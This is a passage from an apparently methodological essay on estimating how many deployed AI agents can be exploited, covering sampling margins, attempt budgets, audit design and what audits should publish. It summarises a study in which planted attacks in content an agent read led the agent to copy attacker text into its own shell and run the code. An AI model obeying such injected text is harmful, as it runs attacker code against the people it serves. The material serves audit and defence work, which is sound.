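| 0.8 | 36% | 74% | 74,000 |
| 0.9 | 32% | 66% | 65,600 |
| 0.95 | 30% | 62% | 62,000 |

A test with a sensitivity of 0.5 should flag at most half of any group, even if every agent in it is exploitable. The test flagged 60% of the larger group, too many to be plausible by chance. The audit data therefore put a lower limit on the test's sensitivity for that group, but the limit may not hold for popular agents.

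Sharing a model among agents doesn't widen the interval for the day of the audit, because the auditor drew agents at random from the whole population. If the auditor had instead tested 20 agents on each of ten models chosen to represent many others, a correlation of 0.1 between agents on the same model would have raised the sampling margin of error from 8,600 to about 14,700.

Shared models also matter if the regulator uses the estimate later. Suppose the other agents run on ten equally common models and providers replace all ten. If the new models vary around the same average as the old ones, with the same correlation of 0.1, the number of exploitable agents would typically change by about 6,100, and the 95% margin for that change would be 12,000.

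### More agents or more attempts

An auditor who can't make 100 attempts on every agent could make fewer on each and correct for the agents that would have broken later. In this example, the auditor can make 20,000 attempts in total and stops attacking an agent once an attack works. The agents come from the earlier Beta population, in which 10% break on the first attempt, 45% within ten and 80% within 100. The margins below are for the share of agents that break within 100 attempts.

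| Most attempts per agent | Agents tested | Margin, in points | Agents tested if setup costs as much as 20 attempts | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 3.3 | 950 | 15 |
| 10 | 2,740 | 3.3 | 730 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 590 | 3.2 | 370 | 4.1 |

An auditor who allows up to 100 attempts per agent makes only 34 on average, because testing stops at the first success. If setting up an agent took no effort, the three designs would be about equally precise. But the first two margins are valid only if the auditor already knows how to scale 10% or 45% up to 80%, which can't be learned from single attempts. In practice, setup also takes some effort, which favours allowing up to 100 attempts per agent.

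For an average success rate, it is usually better to test more targets. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared two search strategies for agents that answer questions. They split the variance into three parts:

σ_Q²/Q + σ_T²/(QT) + σ_R²/(QTR)

Q is the number of questions, T the number of searches per question and R the number of answers per search. Adding questions shrinks all three parts, but adding answers per search shrinks only the last. With almost the same number of tokens, using 446 questions gave a standard error 33% lower than using 174 questions with five answers per search. The 446-question design also required more than twice as many search requests, and it was unclear which design was cheaper in dollars. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for language models used as judges.

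Some measures need more repeats. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) studied how many human ratings to collect per item when raters disagree. The smallest adequate design almost always had more than ten ratings per item, and extra ratings helped most for measures that depend on the full range of responses. Prevalence at 100 attempts is closer to those measures, because it depends on whether the hardest agents to exploit ever break.

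The best way to divide the 400 tests between the groups depends on what is being estimated. For the total count, nearly all the tests should go to the larger group, because the 200 popular agents add only about 80 agents to the margin of error. For the share of use, the best split is roughly 360 popular agents and 40 others, which cuts the sampling margin of error from about 7 percentage points to about 6.

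Testing 400 of the other agents instead of 200 would narrow the overall margin by only about 3%, so the regulator would do better to change the mix of planted agents. Lee and colleagues recommend running a small pilot, then adding more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. In the example, the best split of 150 planted agents is about 134 exploitable and 16 safe, which reduces the margin due to the measured error rates from 10,600 to 6,800. After that, the money should go towards counting agents more accurately and planting flaws that resemble real ones.

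### The nearest published estimates

No published study appears to have combined all these steps for deployed agents. *AgentLens* (2026) audited five agents but states that it cannot establish how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) states that its counts do not estimate prevalence, because it samples public disclosures rather than deployed systems.

The closest work is by Li and colleagues, who estimated the number of flawed skills on ClawHub. They looked for accidental flaws that would let an agent's input run commands or code. Their scanner flagged 848 skills, and manual review confirmed 315. They checked some of the skills that the scanner's first filter had excluded and estimated that the filter had missed about 39 flawed ones (range 24 to 64). The total is about 354, or 0.7% of the registry. They couldn't estimate how many the scanner's next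 stage had missed, so the true total may be higher.

They also gave 200 of the flagged skills to a live agent and planted attacks in the content it read. The attacker's code ran in 97 cases (48.5%), but the reviewers had judged 56 of those skills to be false alarms. In 95 of the 97 cases, the agent copied the attacker's text into a command line, and its own shell, the program that carries out typed commands, ran the code before the skill started. The attack reached a flaw in the skill itself for only ten of the 200 skills (5%). Scaled up to the 827 flagged skills they sampled from, that is about 41 skills, with an interval of 22 to 74.

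The 48.5% therefore mostly measures the agent. An agent that handles commands this way may be exploitable even if all its skills are sound, and a count of flawed skills would miss it. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, which is much older than the models in most current agents, so the rate may be quite different today.

Li and colleagues also found that skills with a confirmed risk were over-represented among the most downloaded tenth, the opposite of the pattern in the invented example. Copying also makes flaws cluster. Of the 1,350 cases they found in which a skill specified an exact version of a Python package with a known vulnerability, 1,092 came from one file that a single author had copied into 40 skills.

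Estimating E from these skills would require knowing how many agents have each one installed. The 381 skills with a confirmed risk of any kind had 529,181 downloads, but automated copying inflates download counts, and one agent can download many skills.

Liu and colleagues also give a range of 23% to 30% around their 26.1% for skills with a risky pattern, to allow for measurement error and for differences between runs of their classifier. They measured sensitivity on 200 hand-labelled skills and report a margin of 5.3 percentage points, which is the margin for a sample of 200. But sensitivity is measured only on vulnerable skills, and there were 63 of those, so the correct margin is about 9 points.

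### What an audit has to publish

Other researchers can reuse an audit in an estimate like this one only if it reports:

- *The question.* The date, attacker, goal and attacker budget. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also asks evaluators to say whether a result is raw or corrected.
- *The frame.* The list the auditor used, when it was compiled, and how many agents it has in each group.
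- *The selection rule.* Each agent's chance of selection, and how many agents refused, were offline or could not be tested.
- *The attempts.* The attacks, the maximum number of attempts per agent, and when the auditor stopped.
- *The success rule.* What counted as a success, who or what judged it, and the judge's error rates as counts. "40 of 50" lets others calculate a margin, while "80%" does not.
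- *The versions and dates.* The model, settings and tools of each agent, and the day of each test.
- *The results for each agent.* Totals are not enough to reweight the sample or measure how similar agents on the same model are.

Auditors can publish the last item without naming the agents. In the invented audit, each popular agent represents 5 agents and each of the others represents 495, so the data could look like this:

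| Code | Group | Weight | Model | Attempts made | Broke on attempt | Test date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0417 | Other | 495 | A | 37 | 37 | 12 May |
| 0418 | Other | 495 | C | 100 | never | 12 May |
| 0419 | Popular | 5 | A | 4 | 4 | 13 May |

Withholding too much detail makes the data less useful. Yang and colleagues label the six platforms only as A to F, so readers can't weight the leak rates by platform size. Giving approximate sizes might have made this possible, but could also have identified the platforms. Gelman and Carpenter had to use simulated data to test their method for adjusting an unrepresentative sample, because the survey's raw data weren't available.

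Removing names may not be enough to protect an agent, since a group such as popular banking agents on a particular model may have only one member. Auditors can merge small groups and delay publication until operators have had time to fix the flaws. They can usually name the model, because thousands of agents may share it and other researchers need the name to tell when the result is out of date.
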